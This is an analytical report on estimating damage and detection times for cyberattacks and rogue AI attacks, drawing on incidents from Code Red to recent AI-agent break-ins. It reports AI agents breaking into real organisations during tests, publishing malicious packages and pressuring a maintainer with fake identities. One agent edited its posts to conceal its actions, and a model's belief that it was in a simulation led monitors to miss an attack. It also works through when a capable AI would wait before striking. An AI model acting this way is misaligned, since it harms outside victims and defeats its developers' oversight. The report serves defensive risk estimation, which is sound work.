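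Slammer's costs accumulated differently. It carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic overloaded networks for as long as infected machines kept sending it. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) mentions failures in part of Bank of America's cash-machine network and in the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre. Many network operators began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour. By then it had infected almost every machine it could, so blocking relieved the networks but did not limit the spread. This response would therefore save a good deal in an estimate that assigns a cost to each hour of disruption, but nothing in one that assigns a fixed cost to each infected machine.

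### Telling the shapes apart

The most useful evidence is how the attacker works, because an analyst can often establish that before there is much damage to measure. If the attacker's gains make it faster, as stolen machines do for a worm, exponential growth is the natural starting point. A rogue AI confined to a fixed amount of computing power is more like Knight's servers, while one that can run working copies of itself on the machines it breaks into is more like Code Red. Small details can determine how damage grows, as the bug in the first version of Code Red did.

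Measurements can then confirm or correct the choice. At a constant rate, each hour adds the same amount of damage. Under exponential growth, each hour adds a fixed multiple of the previous hour's damage, so hourly damage forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Moore, Shannon and claffy used such a plot to identify Code Red's exponential phase. The two shapes are hard to distinguish in the opening hours, though. After six hours, the exponential attack in the example has done $8.7 million of damage and the constant one $6 million, and the uncertainty about what each loss was worth could easily be larger than that difference.

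A growth rate fitted to the first hours of a single attack also partly reflects luck. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues ran 100 simulations of a worm like Code Red, all with the same settings. After four hours the worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but 80% or more in the fastest runs, because it happened to find a few vulnerable machines early.

A cap is even harder to see in advance. In the logistic equation the growth rate is proportional to 1 − a, so when a worm has infected a tenth of its targets, its growth rate is still 90% of the original. The estimator has to work out the cap from knowledge of the targets, and the obvious count may be wrong. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, cite a survey that found about 6 million web servers running the software that Code Red attacked, but the worm infected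 about 359,000. A cap based on the survey would have been about 17 times too high, partly because many owners had already installed the fix and many servers were not online.

If an analyst chooses the wrong growth model, the forecast error keeps growing in the same direction. When the analyst assumes a constant rate but the attack is exponential, the average hourly damage rises with every update. After 24 hours of the example attack, the average is $5.4 million an hour. Extending that rate gives $260 million by 48 hours, less than an eighth of the true figure. Assuming exponential growth where it doesn't hold soon produces absurd numbers. If Code Red infections had kept doubling every 23 minutes from 16:30 until midnight, the number of infected machines would have grown more than 700,000-fold.

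A model with the right general shape can still be wrong about the end of an attack. The logistic curve fitted Code Red's early spread well, but according to Zou and colleagues it cannot explain why the number of probes fell in the last hours before midnight, because infected machines in that model never stop probing. They added the effects of people disconnecting, patching or filtering machines during the outbreak, and of the worm's own traffic slowing its spread. By 19:00 UTC, Code Red had infected almost every vulnerable machine online according to the logistic model, but about 60% according to the revised one, which means a defender who acted then could still have protected many machines. The fall was visible only in the counts of probes per hour. A running total of infected machines cannot go down, even when machines are repaired, so an estimator should plot the damage rate as well as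 the total.

Some attacks follow none of these curves. In the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents' hourly activity fell on the second day, peaked on the third and then declined. The agents came from OpenAI's own test runs, so there was no obvious reason for a successful break-in to increase their number. For an attack like that, the analyst can calculate the same integral in steps, by dividing the exposure time into periods, estimating the damage rate in each from what the attacker was doing, and adding up the damage from all the periods. This works better for a past attack with good records than for a future one, for which the analyst still has to assume a curve.

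## Separating damage that containment cannot prevent

The growth curves above assume that harm stops when the attacker does, and that an earlier response would always have prevented some of it. Both assumptions can fail. An attacker may wipe a company's computers before anyone can react, and the company may go on losing money for weeks after the attacker has gone. A fuller estimate has three terms:

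total damage = fixed damage + damage during exposure + tail damage

Fixed damage is harm that happens too early or too suddenly for any feasible response to prevent. The middle term is the total from the growth curves, minus anything already counted as fixed. Tail damage is harm that continues after containment, such as business lost while machines are being repaired, or new infections after responders stop the release of a disease.

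Some losses seem to count as both fixed damage and tail damage. If wiped computers keep a factory shut for two weeks, faster repairs could have shortened the shutdown, even though no response could have saved the computers. The simplest approach is to count the computers as fixed damage and the lost production as tail damage, so that each loss appears once and the tail contains what a faster recovery could reduce.

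Suppose the attack that does $2 million of damage an hour for 40 hours also destroys $30 million of data in the first minute, and the victims lose another $90 million during repairs. The total is $200 million. Halving the detection time from 30 hours to 15 still saves $30 million, but that is 15% of the total, compared with 37.5% when only the hourly damage was counted.

The saving is larger if a longer attack leaves more to repair. Tail damage is then roughly

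machines disabled by the time of containment × loss per machine per hour × average hours to repair

If the attacker disables machines at a steady pace, ending the attack after 25 hours instead of 40 also cuts the tail by 37.5%, or about $34 million, which brings the total saving to about $64 million. An analyst who treats the tail as constant would miss more than half of that saving.

### NotPetya: destruction within minutes

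On 27 June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a worm that left infected computers unusable. They got it into companies through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program whose update servers they had hijacked. WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018) cites a White House assessment of more than $10 billion in total damage. The worm took 45 seconds to bring down the network of a large Ukrainian bank and 16 seconds to infect part of a transit hub.

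The drug company Merck and the shipping company Maersk have both given figures for how fast NotPetya spread through their networks. At Merck, it infected about 10,000 machines within 90 seconds, about 20,000 within five minutes and more than 40,000 in the end, according to *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), a New Jersey Appellate Division ruling on the company's insurance claim. At Maersk, it infected 55,000 user devices and 7,000 servers within seven minutes, when it "ran out of things to infect", according to Adam Banks, the company's technology chief at the time, in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief*. Banks's numbers are approximate, since the same article gives Maersk only 6,200 servers in all.

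Maersk's staff needed more than two hours to disconnect the network, according to WIRED. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk's Former CISO*, which reports a 2025 talk by Banks, puts it at six to eight hours. Maersk's chair put the cost of the attack at $250 million to $300 million. If the worm really had finished after seven minutes, disconnecting an hour sooner would have saved almost nothing. The simple formula would put the saving at $150 million, because $300 million over two hours is $2.5 million a minute.

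Most of Maersk's loss came afterwards. The company could not take new bookings for several days, turned trucks away from its terminals and reimbursed customers who had to reroute their cargo. It rebuilt its network in 10 days, but some staff kept working on the software for close to two months, and Banks says full recovery took three months. NotPetya had wiped nearly all of Maersk's domain controllers, the servers that record who may use which systems. Luckily, a power cut had taken one in West Africa offline, and Banks thinks the surviving copy shortened the recovery by up to four weeks. Banks's later estimate of the cost, $700 million before lost revenue, is more than double the chair's, so the size of these later losses is also uncertain.

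The damage that containment cannot prevent depends on the fastest response defenders could manage. Nobody could have organised a shutdown of Maersk by telephone in seven minutes, but software could have acted in that time. Maersk later installed a system that disconnects suspicious devices automatically, and when a related worm called Bad Rabbit reached an employee's computer in Russia, it affected no other device on the network, though Banks acknowledges that the two attacks were not identical. At Merck, a cut-off that worked after 90 seconds would have spared about three-quarters of the machines. An analyst should therefore state the fastest feasible response time and count only the harm done before then as unpreventable by containment.

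Prevention can reduce fixed damage too. NotPetya spread through Maersk with an administrator's stolen credentials, and Banks guesses that it would have hit only 400 to 500 machines if nobody had held standing administrator rights.

### The CrowdStrike update: 78 minutes of exposure, days of repairs

The security company CrowdStrike accidentally caused one of the clearest cases of tail damage. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) dates the withdrawal to 05:27, 78 minutes later. By then more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing the update did not fix those machines, because someone had to get to each one and repair it by hand. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods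 only on 22 July.

| Case | Time until the spread ended | Recovery | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, all customers | 78 minutes | 97% of Windows sensors online after 6 days, 99% after 11 | $5.4 billion for large US companies alone |
| CrowdStrike update, Delta Air Lines | 78 minutes | 5 days of cancelled flights | $500 million |
| NotPetya, Maersk | 7 minutes | 10 days to rebuild the network, 2 to 3 months in full | $250–300 million, or $700 million before lost revenue |

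The percentages come from CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). They make the recovery look faster than it was because they compare all Windows machines running CrowdStrike's software with the number online before the update, including many that never crashed. The $5.4 billion is an early model estimate from *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), a press release by the insurance firm Parametrix. It covers direct losses to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

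Recovery times varied widely even though the update was live for the same 78 minutes everywhere. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, scanned hospitals' internet services and found disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of the outages they timed by scanning network addresses, 58% ended within six hours and 8% lasted more than 48. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights. It expected to lose $380 million in revenue and spend another $170 million, mainly on passengers' expenses and crews (Fortune, 2024). A $50 million saving on fuel, listed in the filing reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024), brings the net loss to $500 million. Parametrix had estimated that six large US airlines would lose about $860 million in total. If both figures are right, Delta lost roughly seven times as much as the average of the other five.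 Some of that gap may reflect how many machines each airline ran the software on, but Delta's five days of cancellations suggest that slow recovery explains much of it.

Faster withdrawal would still have helped, because computers that first connected after 05:27 were unaffected. Dividing $5.4 billion by 78 minutes gives about $69 million a minute, even though companies lost most of that money later. If machines crashed at a steady pace, each minute of faster withdrawal would have saved about that much. If most of them received the update in the first few minutes, cutting the last minutes would have saved much less. CrowdStrike now releases such updates to one group of machines after another, which gives its staff time to notice a fault before most customers have it. A quick response can therefore prevent damage that was previously almost unavoidable.

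### An attacker that waits

NotPetya's damage may have been impossible to contain once the attack began on 27 June, but the attackers could have been detected earlier. Merck's investigation, which the court quotes, concluded that they had gained access to M.E.Doc's update system before 14 April, at least 74 days earlier. For much of that time, they could collect information from customers' networks and send instructions to those networks. Detecting them in May could have prevented the whole attack.

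Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, has waited far longer. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory by the US cyber-defence agency, the NSA, the FBI and others, reports that the group had kept footholds in some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims were mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. Once inside, the group did very little. It used real employees' accounts and the tools already on the machines, deleted selected logs, and in some cases may have avoided logging in outside working hours. In one network it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years, apparently to keep its access current. The agencies concluded with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war. In one confirmed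 case it had reached a control system and could have moved to a second.

An attacker that waits before striking does almost no damage until it strikes, and then the damage rate may be enormous. Multiplying a five-year wait by a damage rate therefore makes no sense. The longer the attacker goes unnoticed, the more likely it is to strike before anyone finds it. Suppose a strike would cost $10 billion and has a 5% chance of happening in any year. If defenders find and remove the attacker after five years, the chance that it has already struck is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and the expected damage is $2.3 billion. If they do so after one year, the expected damage is $500 million. Detection time still matters a great deal on a scale of years, but finding the attacker one hour sooner at the end of the five years reduces expected damage by only about $45,000.

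The calculation assumes that removal is complete. CISA describes Volt Typhoon returning to the same organisations over several years, so defenders who remove it once may have to detect and contain it again.

### Would a capable AI wait until containment was useless?

One objection to the whole time model is that a sufficiently capable AI would be a patient attacker. It would wait until it could do decisive harm at once or had too many footholds for anyone to remove, and a faster response would then prevent none of the damage that mattered.

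Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, worked out when waiting pays. They had governments in mind, but the reasoning applies to any attacker with a hidden way into a target. Each year the attacker sees how much is at stake and decides whether to strike. If it strikes, it can use the same access again next year with probability S, which they call stealth. If it waits, the access survives with probability P, or persistence. The attacker sets a threshold and strikes whenever the stakes reach it. The access is then worth

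V = qG / (1 − wP + qw(P − S))

where q is the chance that a year's stakes reach the threshold, G is the average gain when they do, and w is the value today of a unit of gain next year. A low threshold means frequent strikes for small gains, while a high one risks losing the access before using it.

In their example, the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, w is 0.9, and S is half of P. If unused access is certain to survive the year, the attacker does best by waiting for stakes of 4 or more. If it has only a 10% chance of surviving, the attacker should strike at once, however low the stakes. Rare but very large stakes make waiting more attractive. If the six values are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, an attacker whose unused access is certain to survive should wait for 16 or 32.

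The objection therefore describes a possible case. An AI that could gain vastly more from a later strike, and that would be shut down after a failed one, has good reason to wait as long as its access is safe. But its developer may retrain it, replace it with a newer model or discover what it has been doing, and each of these risks lowers persistence. An AI that expects to lose its chance may have to act before it is ready, when defenders are more likely to be able to contain it. Axelrod and Iliev use the same reasoning to explain the timing of Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Stuxnet relied on four unknown software flaws, so its makers had reason to use it soon. Axelrod and Iliev chose the parameters after the event, so the case illustrates their model more than it tests it.

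The reply is weaker if the AI expects its successor to share its goals, because it then loses little by being replaced. It also fails if the AI can wait without doing anything wrong. Volt Typhoon had to break in and steal passwords, and those acts gave defenders something to find. An AI that already has the access it needs might do nothing unauthorised before the strike. Detection time would not begin until then, and only testing the AI beforehand or limiting what it can reach could reduce the damage.

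Some AI systems have no reason to delay an attack. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, an attacker whose stakes never change should strike immediately and keep attacking. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for instance, needed results before their test ended. Immediate attacks will be overrepresented in any record of known attacks, because an AI that is still waiting does not appear in it.

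### A test for the time model

Four questions show whether the time model suits a scenario, and what to do if it doesn't.

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Can defenders cut the attacker off at all? | There is no containment time to estimate, and only earlier precautions can help. |
| Would most of the harm still lie ahead when the fastest feasible response took effect? | Count the harm already done as fixed, and look to prevention or automatic cut-offs. |
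| Would ending the attack sooner leave less to repair? | Treat the tail as a separate cost that depends on the speed of recovery. |
| Does harm begin soon after the first unauthorised act? | Estimate the chance of a strike before detection, and start the damage rate at the strike. |

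## Estimating how long an attack goes unnoticed

Analysts use records of past intrusions to estimate how long a future attack would go unnoticed. Two of the best-known records, both covering roughly 2025, differ by a factor of 13. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, found that the typical intruder was present for 14 days before anyone noticed. IBM found an average of 183 days. If an attacker does $1 million of damage a day, the victim loses $14 million before detection using Mandiant's figure and $183 million using IBM's.

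### Why one record gives 14 days and the other 183

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the targeted attacks that the company's consultants investigated in 2025. It measures dwell time, the number of days an intruder was present before detection. The median dwell time rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. It was 122 days for espionage cases and also for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get hired for remote jobs under false identities and then use the access that the jobs give them.

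Mandiant also recorded who first noticed each intrusion. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, has a pattern of its own.

| Who noticed or revealed the intrusion | All cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party, who told the victim | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker, who told the victim | 14% | 44% |

The share of intrusions that victims discovered themselves was up from 43% the year before, but they still learned of nearly half from someone else.

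IBM takes its figures from a yearly study with the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that suffered data breaches, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, dates the breaches to between March 2025 and February 2026. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), the researchers interviewed people about breaches in 16 countries and 17 industries, and the organisations took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. The average exposure time was therefore 247 days.

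The two records differ partly because Mandiant reports a median and IBM reports a mean. If 11 intrusions went unnoticed for 1, 2, 4, 7, 10, 14, 30, 60, 120, 300 and 500 days, the median would be 14 days, the same as Mandiant's, but the mean would be 95 days because a few very long cases raise it.

The mean is better than the median for estimating expected damage at a constant rate. At $1 million a day, these 11 attackers do $1,048 million of damage before detection, or about $95 million each. Multiplying the daily rate by the median gives only $14 million each, which misses 85% of the total. The median is still useful for describing a typical attack, and a few extreme cases affect it much less than the mean.

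The difference between a median and a mean probably does not explain the whole gap, though. Durations like these often fit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. A lognormal distribution with a median of 14 days and a mean of 183 would have to be extremely spread out, with about 1% of the intrusions lasting more than six and a half years and accounting for half of all the days. Intrusions can last for years, as Volt Typhoon's five-year footholds show, but such long ones are very unlikely to make up that much of the total in an ordinary sample of breaches. The two companies must also have been looking at different kinds of cases, or measuring them differently.

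Mandiant and IBM sample different organisations and use different evidence to date attacks. Mandiant sees organisations that discovered a targeted attack and hired specialists to investigate it. The Ponemon Institute, which conducts IBM's study, approaches organisations that have had a data breach, whether or not they hired outside investigators. Mandiant's consultants work out when an intruder arrived from the traces left on the victim's machines, while interviewees in IBM's study report what their organisation believes happened. An interviewee may count a breach as identified only once the organisation has confirmed that data was stolen, which could be weeks after the first alarm. Investigators' dates are more reliable as long as the traces survive.

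Both companies also sell security services, and long detection times help to sell them. According to Alston & Bird, IBM found that organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security work identified and contained breaches about 65 days faster than those that didn't. IBM sells such tools, and the comparison cannot show that they caused the difference, because a company that can afford them probably has a larger security team too. These are reasons not to base an estimate on one vendor's figure, though they aren't evidence that either company got its numbers wrong.

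### How missing cases distort the estimate

Both records omit undiscovered intrusions, which are likely to be the longest, so detection looks faster than it is. Suppose defenders have not yet found the three longest intrusions in the invented sample.

| Cases in the record | Number | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All intrusions | 11 | 14 days | 95 days |
| Three longest still undiscovered | 8 | 8.5 days | 16 days |
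| Defenders then find the 120-day case | 9 | 10 days | 28 days |

Leaving out the hidden intrusions lowers the median by about 40% and the mean by more than 80%. In practice, nobody knows how many intrusions remain hidden. If an analyst knew there were three, they could easily recover the true median, because it depends only on the order of the cases and the hidden ones belong at the long end. They still couldn't calculate the mean until the hidden intrusions were found.

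In the last row, the published dwell time went up even though defenders got better at finding intruders. The rise in Mandiant's figure from 11 days to 14 could therefore partly reflect better detection, especially since victims were finding more of the intrusions themselves.

Even when defenders find a long intrusion, they may be unable to tell when it began. Mandiant reports an average dwell time of 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders a hidden way back into a network. Organisations commonly keep their logs for only 90 days. If those logs are the only evidence, an intruder who arrived more than a year ago may appear to have arrived three months ago. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) adds that attackers run BRICKSTORM in the memory of network devices such as routers, which have little storage and cannot run ordinary security tools, so few traces survive.

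Ransomware distorts the figures in another way. When attackers announce themselves with a ransom note, the dwell time measures how long they chose to wait, and the defenders might have taken much longer to notice on their own. To estimate the defenders' own speed, an analyst should take a ransom note on day 10 to mean only that they hadn't noticed the intrusion in 10 days. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to handle patients who leave a trial early, counts each of these intrusions as unnoticed until the day of the note and then drops it from the calculation. If the 4-day and 10-day intrusions in the full sample of 11 ended in ransom notes, the method raises the median from 14 days to 30. It assumes that defenders would have found those two intruders about as fast as the others.

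The median can also move because the mix of cases changes. Mandiant attributes the latest rise mainly to the number of espionage and North Korean IT-worker cases. Among the attackers it tracked, the share of espionage groups rose from 8% to 16%, while that of groups seeking money fell from 55% to 41%. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, attributes the rise in the median to attackers becoming better at evading defences.

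A rough calculation suggests that the changing mix of attacks could explain the whole rise. Suppose that espionage made up 8% of cases in one year and 16% in the next, and that every espionage case lasted longer than the overall median. The overall median would then be at the 54th percentile of the remaining cases in the first year and the 60th in the second. If about two-thirds of the remaining cases lie within a factor of six of their own median, that shift would raise the overall median from 11 days to 14, even if no kind of attack became harder to detect. This is only a rough guide, because Mandiant's percentages count groups of attackers and one group may be behind many cases. Still, an analyst who can say what kind of attack to expect should use the figure for that kind rather than the overall median.

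### How long AI agents have gone unnoticed

Estimating how long a rogue AI attack would go unnoticed requires data on how long people take to notice an AI system acting without authorisation. Records of human intruders are a substitute for that data. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published the first useful figures in 2026.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model broke into the systems of a real organisation during a test. In each test, the model had to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The earliest activity dated from April, and 84 to 114 days passed before Anthropic noticed. Anthropic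 began searching its test records on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in two days earlier, and by the next day it had found the three incidents among 141,006 runs. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had detected anything.

In September Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems in January. Anthropic found it in August, 182 to 242 days later, while gathering records for METR. The July search had missed a whole set of test records that also involved internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no other incident as severe.

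This search makes Anthropic's figures more informative than their small number suggests. Mandiant cannot inspect the networks of organisations that never called it, but an AI developer can go back through what its models did and look for attacks that everyone missed. The result still depends on the reviewer. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitors to the same conclusion.

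A minor case took almost as long to come to light as the April attack. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. The 81-day delay covers both detection and reporting, so it is an upper limit on Anthropic's detection time. Acts that do almost no harm give people little reason to notice them, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates this group of incidents as much less severe than the break-ins, with minimal real-world effects.

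AISI detected its incident much faster. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, which it had deliberately given internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The unauthorised activity began on Saturday 25 July. On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

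| Incident | First known act | Recognised | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks outside systems | January | August | 182–242 days |
| Earliest of the three break-ins disclosed in July | April | 23–24 July | 84–114 days |
| False police tip | 18 July | By 7 October | At most 81 days |
| AISI's hacking exercise | 25 July | 28 July | About 3 days |

All of these figures depended partly on luck. AISI caught its agent because the agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, which hosted the software project. General security monitoring raised the alert, because AISI was not monitoring the exercise itself while it ran. An agent that never used Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer, and AISI is now auditing past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. Anthropic's detection times depended on when OpenAI announced its incident. If OpenAI had done so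 a month later, Anthropic might well have taken a month longer to find its own.

The figures are also limited by how new these systems are. An incident that happened in January and came to light by August went unnoticed for at most eight months, whereas Mandiant's cases can include intruders who arrived years ago. As time passes, the record of AI incidents could include longer delays.

### When the attack ends before anyone notices

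In Anthropic's cases, detection took far longer than the attacks. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work and ended weeks or months before anyone looked. Multiplying an hourly damage rate by the 84 days or more that passed after the April incident would overstate the harm at least 59-fold. The length of the run is a better measure of exposure, unless the agent left something behind that kept acting.

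The months of delay did harm by leaving the cause in place. All four incidents took place in test environments built by the same outside partner, and in all four a configuration error had left the internet open. As long as nobody knew about the problem, each new run was another chance of an attack, and four separate runs attacked the same company. For attacks of this kind the estimate becomes

damage = attacks per month × damage per attack × months until someone notices

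Time still multiplies the damage, but it does so by increasing the number of attacks.

One step in an attack can also be detected long before anyone recognises the whole attack. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour. By then, 15 machines had installed and run it, and one of them had exposed passwords that the model used to enter a security company's systems. Nobody recognised that an AI system was attacking real companies until Anthropic reviewed its records.

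The main reason for the long delays was how Anthropic checked its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that, apart from some high-risk tests, it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of the records after the fact. If reviewers look at a random fraction s of all runs and recognise every attack they see, they catch an attack involving n runs with probability

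1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Reviewing a 10% sample of runs gives a 10% chance of catching an attack confined to a single run, as three of Anthropic's four incidents were. The other incident involved four runs, which raises the chance to 34%. An attack as large as the one on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents, would almost certainly appear in the sample, though perhaps only after it was over. Sampling therefore tends to miss small attacks, which can go unnoticed for months.

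Anthropic has since added a classifier that watches tests as they run. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's trials, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the earlier incidents, but they have not yet been shown to catch an incident that nobody anticipated.

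### Ranges for three kinds of attack

An overt attack does harm that people can see as it happens, for example by shutting down services or publishing malicious software. Mandiant's 14 days is too long for such an attack because it includes the time intruders spent hiding before they did anything visible. The hour that PyPI needed, the roughly two days Hugging Face took to recognise its intruders and the three days at AISI are better comparisons. A defensible range is one hour to three days. If people watch the target continuously, the lower end should be minutes, as when a stock exchange called Knight Capital about its trades.

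Espionage is the closest match for a stealthy attack on an outside organisation. Mandiant's median of 122 days can serve as the median here, and BRICKSTORM's 393 days suggests an upper end of about 400. If one attack in ten goes unnoticed for more than 400 days and the times are lognormal, one in ten is noticed within about 37 days and the mean is about 187 days. That mean is close to IBM's 183, but partly by coincidence, because IBM's sample is not limited to stealthy attacks. The true times are probably longer, since the most successful spies are missing from the record.

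Detection time is hardest to estimate for an attack from inside the developer's own systems, because the record is so short. Detection times range from AISI's three days to the eight months that Anthropic may have needed to find the January incident. OpenAI's was 11 days, measured from renewed internet access to the July alert, and the false tip went unnoticed for at most 81 days. The other two incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July may have taken less time to find than the April one, so one to three months is a reasonable middle range.

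| Kind of attack | Closest records | Range | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | PyPI, Hugging Face, AISI | 1 hour to 3 days | About 1 day |
| Stealthy, against an outside organisation | Espionage cases, BRICKSTORM | 5 weeks to 400 days | About 120 days |
| Inside the developer's systems, without live monitoring | Anthropic, AISI, OpenAI | 3 days to 8 months | 1 to 3 months |

The range for developers comes mostly from agents that made little effort to hide. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence, although AISI's agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless after somebody challenged it. The range for stealthy attacks is safer to use for an AI system that deliberately hides from its developer. The North Korean IT workers are a useful comparison because they also start with legitimate access and have to avoid attracting attention. Employers took a median of 122 days to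 find them.

Developers with live monitoring need two estimates, one for attacks that the monitor catches and one for attacks that it misses. Suppose that a monitor catches nine out of ten attacks within minutes and the tenth goes unnoticed for 90 days. The mean detection time is about nine days, though no attack goes unnoticed for close to that long. If damage accrues at a constant rate, the mean still gives the right expected loss. If damage grows exponentially, the result can be very wrong, because nearly all the expected loss comes from the one attack that the monitor missed. In that case, the analyst should calculate the damage separately for caught and missed attacks and weight each result by its probability.

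## Adjusting the estimate for an attacker that works at machine speed

Most of the detection times in industry records come from human intruders. An AI system can act many times faster, and how much this adds to the damage depends on whether defenders also notice it sooner. In the example below, an attacker that works 100 times faster does 100 times the damage if defenders take just as long to notice it, and 17.5 times the damage if they notice it sooner.

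### How fast attacks now move

Published attack speeds measure different things, and some involve little or no AI. The best known is breakout time, which runs from an intruder's first access to its first move onto another machine. For intruders seeking money, it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, according to CrowdStrike (2026), and the fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of first access. CrowdStrike calls the average a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The company credits AI with the acceleration, but we can't tell how much AI contributed because the average includes intruders who didn't use it.

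Breakout time covers only an intruder's first move to another machine, so it should not be used as the doubling time in a growth formula. An intruder that reaches a second machine within half an hour may stay there for days. If the number of compromised machines doubled every 29 minutes, one machine would become hundreds of trillions within a day.

Mandiant has recorded an even larger change among criminal groups that specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group, which may install ransomware. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, a factor of at least 1,300. Better organisation explains much of the drop, because the first group now often installs its partner's preferred software during the break-in, so the partner can start work as soon as it connects. Kutscher adds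 that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches. Although hand-offs became faster, the median dwell time rose in 2025.

Two other intrusions used AI agents. Both were misuse rather than rogue AI attacks, because people chose the targets, but they still help show how fast AI agents can work. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. At its peak the AI made thousands of requests, at a rate of several a second. Two a second would be 7,200 an hour, so the peak may have lasted only an hour or so, and the average rate may have been very different.

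Despite the attack's speed, Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude also overstated its findings, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the human operators had to check its results. An estimate that multiplies actions per hour by harm per action should therefore use the average harm across all actions, including the many that achieve nothing.

The security company Sysdig recorded a much shorter attack on 10 May 2026. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, describes an intruder that entered through an exposed programming tool and ended by copying an internal database. The last phase took 113 seconds. Clark puts the whole attack at under an hour, but the article's timestamps span about 69 minutes, including a 48-minute pause. Clark attributes only the later stages to an AI agent, based on the intruder's behaviour. For instance, the commands included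 a planning note in Chinese and a guess at the database's contents that a prepared script would have had no reason to contain. Sysdig acknowledged in a later article that it had seen the agent's actions but not the model behind them.

AISI's tests come closer to measuring what an AI system can do alone. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports on a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no planted way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

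| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Speeds like these go out of date quickly. In April, AISI had found only one model that could finish an easier network, and it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

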